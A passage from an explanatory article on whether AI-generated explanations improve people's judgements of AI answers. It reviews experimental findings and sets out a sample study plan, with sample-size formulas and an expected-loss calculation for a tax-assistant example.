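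None of these differences is statistically reliable. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so the difference between any two has a margin of error of about 13 points, or more because each person made several judgements. The two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only 7 points, which is within that margin. Overall accuracy is based on about 200 judgements per condition, and its highest and lowest values, 60.4% and 53.8%, are also too close to distinguish reliably. Palod and colleagues call some of the increases significant but report no significance tests.

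The two-sided explanation is still promising and deserves a larger test. The paper's example, a correct solution to an integral, shows one weakness. The argument against the solution lists mistakes that somebody could have made, such as getting a sign wrong, but gives no evidence that R1 made them. If a model must always produce objections, it will produce them for right answers too, and people may learn to ignore them. For the home office, the useful argument against $750 is that employees can't claim it. The designer can cover this with a stated assumption, without asking a model to invent more doubts.

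### Whether explanations improve decisions in general

The largest body of evidence comes from systems that classify cases. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Among 7,706 participants, people who saw AI advice with an explanation did 0.09 standard deviations better than those who saw only the advice. At that difference, the average person with an explanation would outperform about 54% of the people without one. People with both advice and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than those with no help, so most of the benefit came from the advice.

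Even 0.09 may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, and the 0.05 could be due to chance. Haag found no significant difference between showing factor influence, counterfactuals and similar past cases. But the participants were classifying cases, whereas someone who was refused a loan and has to find a wrong record might benefit much more from a counterfactual.

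Experiments that analyze right and wrong outputs separately help explain the small average effect. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether it was right or wrong. Much later work, including the experiment by Kim and colleagues, has found the same. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the extra reliance on AI predictions came largely from cases where the predictions were wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change.

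Explanations have also helped people in some studies. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts, and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI system's help, and found that explanations could reduce overreliance when they made checking the system's answer easy compared with doing the task.

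### Why the results conflict

The maze experiments suggest one reason is that studies differ widely in how hard the task is and how hard the output is to check. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about checking.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on what the user already knows. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who said they knew the answer to a problem judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation, and 61.5% with arguments for and against. People who could not solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly with no explanation, 56.7% with arguments for and against, and 58.9% with reasoning text. These groups are small, but it makes sense that invented objections would distract someone who already knows the answer and help someone who has no other way to judge the AI's answer.

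The effect of an explanation also depends on how accurate people believe the system is. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), explanations improved performance more noticeably among participants who perceived the system's accuracy as low than among those who perceived it as high.

The system's error rate can change which explanation helps people more, even if they behave identically. At the acceptance rates in the table above, when half the answers are wrong, the two-sided explanation gives 60.4% correct judgements and the one-sided justification 58.0%. If the assistant were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, the figures would be 66.2% and 70.8%. The one-sided justification gives more correct judgements once the assistant is right more than about 64% of the time.

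Someone who accepted every answer from that assistant would be right 90% of the time, which beats both. This is a reason to measure the harm done by each kind of mistake as well as the number of mistakes. Accepting one wrong drug dose can do more harm than rejecting many right ones.

### A test that a product team could run

The following plan is for the home-office answer. The numbers are examples that a team would replace with its own.

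1. **Check the claims.** List every claim in the explanation about how the output arose. For each one, change the input and run the system 30 times with and without the change. Remove any claim that fails. Check sources, sums and conditions separately.
2. **Watch people without an explanation.** Give about ten people the bare answer and note which errors they miss. *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests such a pilot because it shows what information people lack. If nobody thinks about employment, the explanation should start there.
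3. **Choose the outputs.** Collect real answers, have a tax expert mark them right or wrong, and give each participant four of each. Use the assistant's own mistakes where possible, because invented ones may be easier to spot.
4. **Assign people at random** to no explanation, an empty explanation or the real one. Recruit people who resemble the users, and pay a bonus for correct decisions so that they have something to lose.
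5. **Record what they do.** Ask whether they would enter the figure on their return, and log how long they take and whether they open the source. Ask about satisfaction last, if at all.
6. **Decide in advance what would count as success**, such as a drop of 10 points in acceptance of wrong outputs with no more than a small drop for right ones.

The sixth step determines how many people the team needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements per group is

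n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong outputs from 54% to 44% requires an n of about 388 judgements per group. Each person judges four wrong outputs, but one person's judgements tend to be similar, so they carry less information than judgements from four people. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the team has to multiply n by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6, which gives about 621 judgements, or 156 people, per group. Three groups need 468 people. By the same calculation, a study with 25 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more.

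A small team may not be able to run a study this large. It can drop the group that gets no explanation and keep the group that gets an empty one, or look only for large effects. With 25 people per group, it shouldn't treat a 7-point difference as a finding.

Afterwards, the team should convert the rates to everyday conditions. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time in normal use, that rejecting a right answer costs a user $180, and that accepting a wrong one costs $150, as in the earlier examples. The expected loss per user is

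0.90 × (1 − R) × $180 + 0.10 × W × $150

With invented test results, this gives:

| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 58% | $41.10 |
| Empty explanation | 85% | 62% | $33.60 |
| Real explanation | 88% | 35% | $24.69 |

The real explanation saves $16.41 per user compared with no explanation. The empty explanation saves $7.50 by making people more agreeable, so only the remaining $8.91 is due to what the real explanation tells them.
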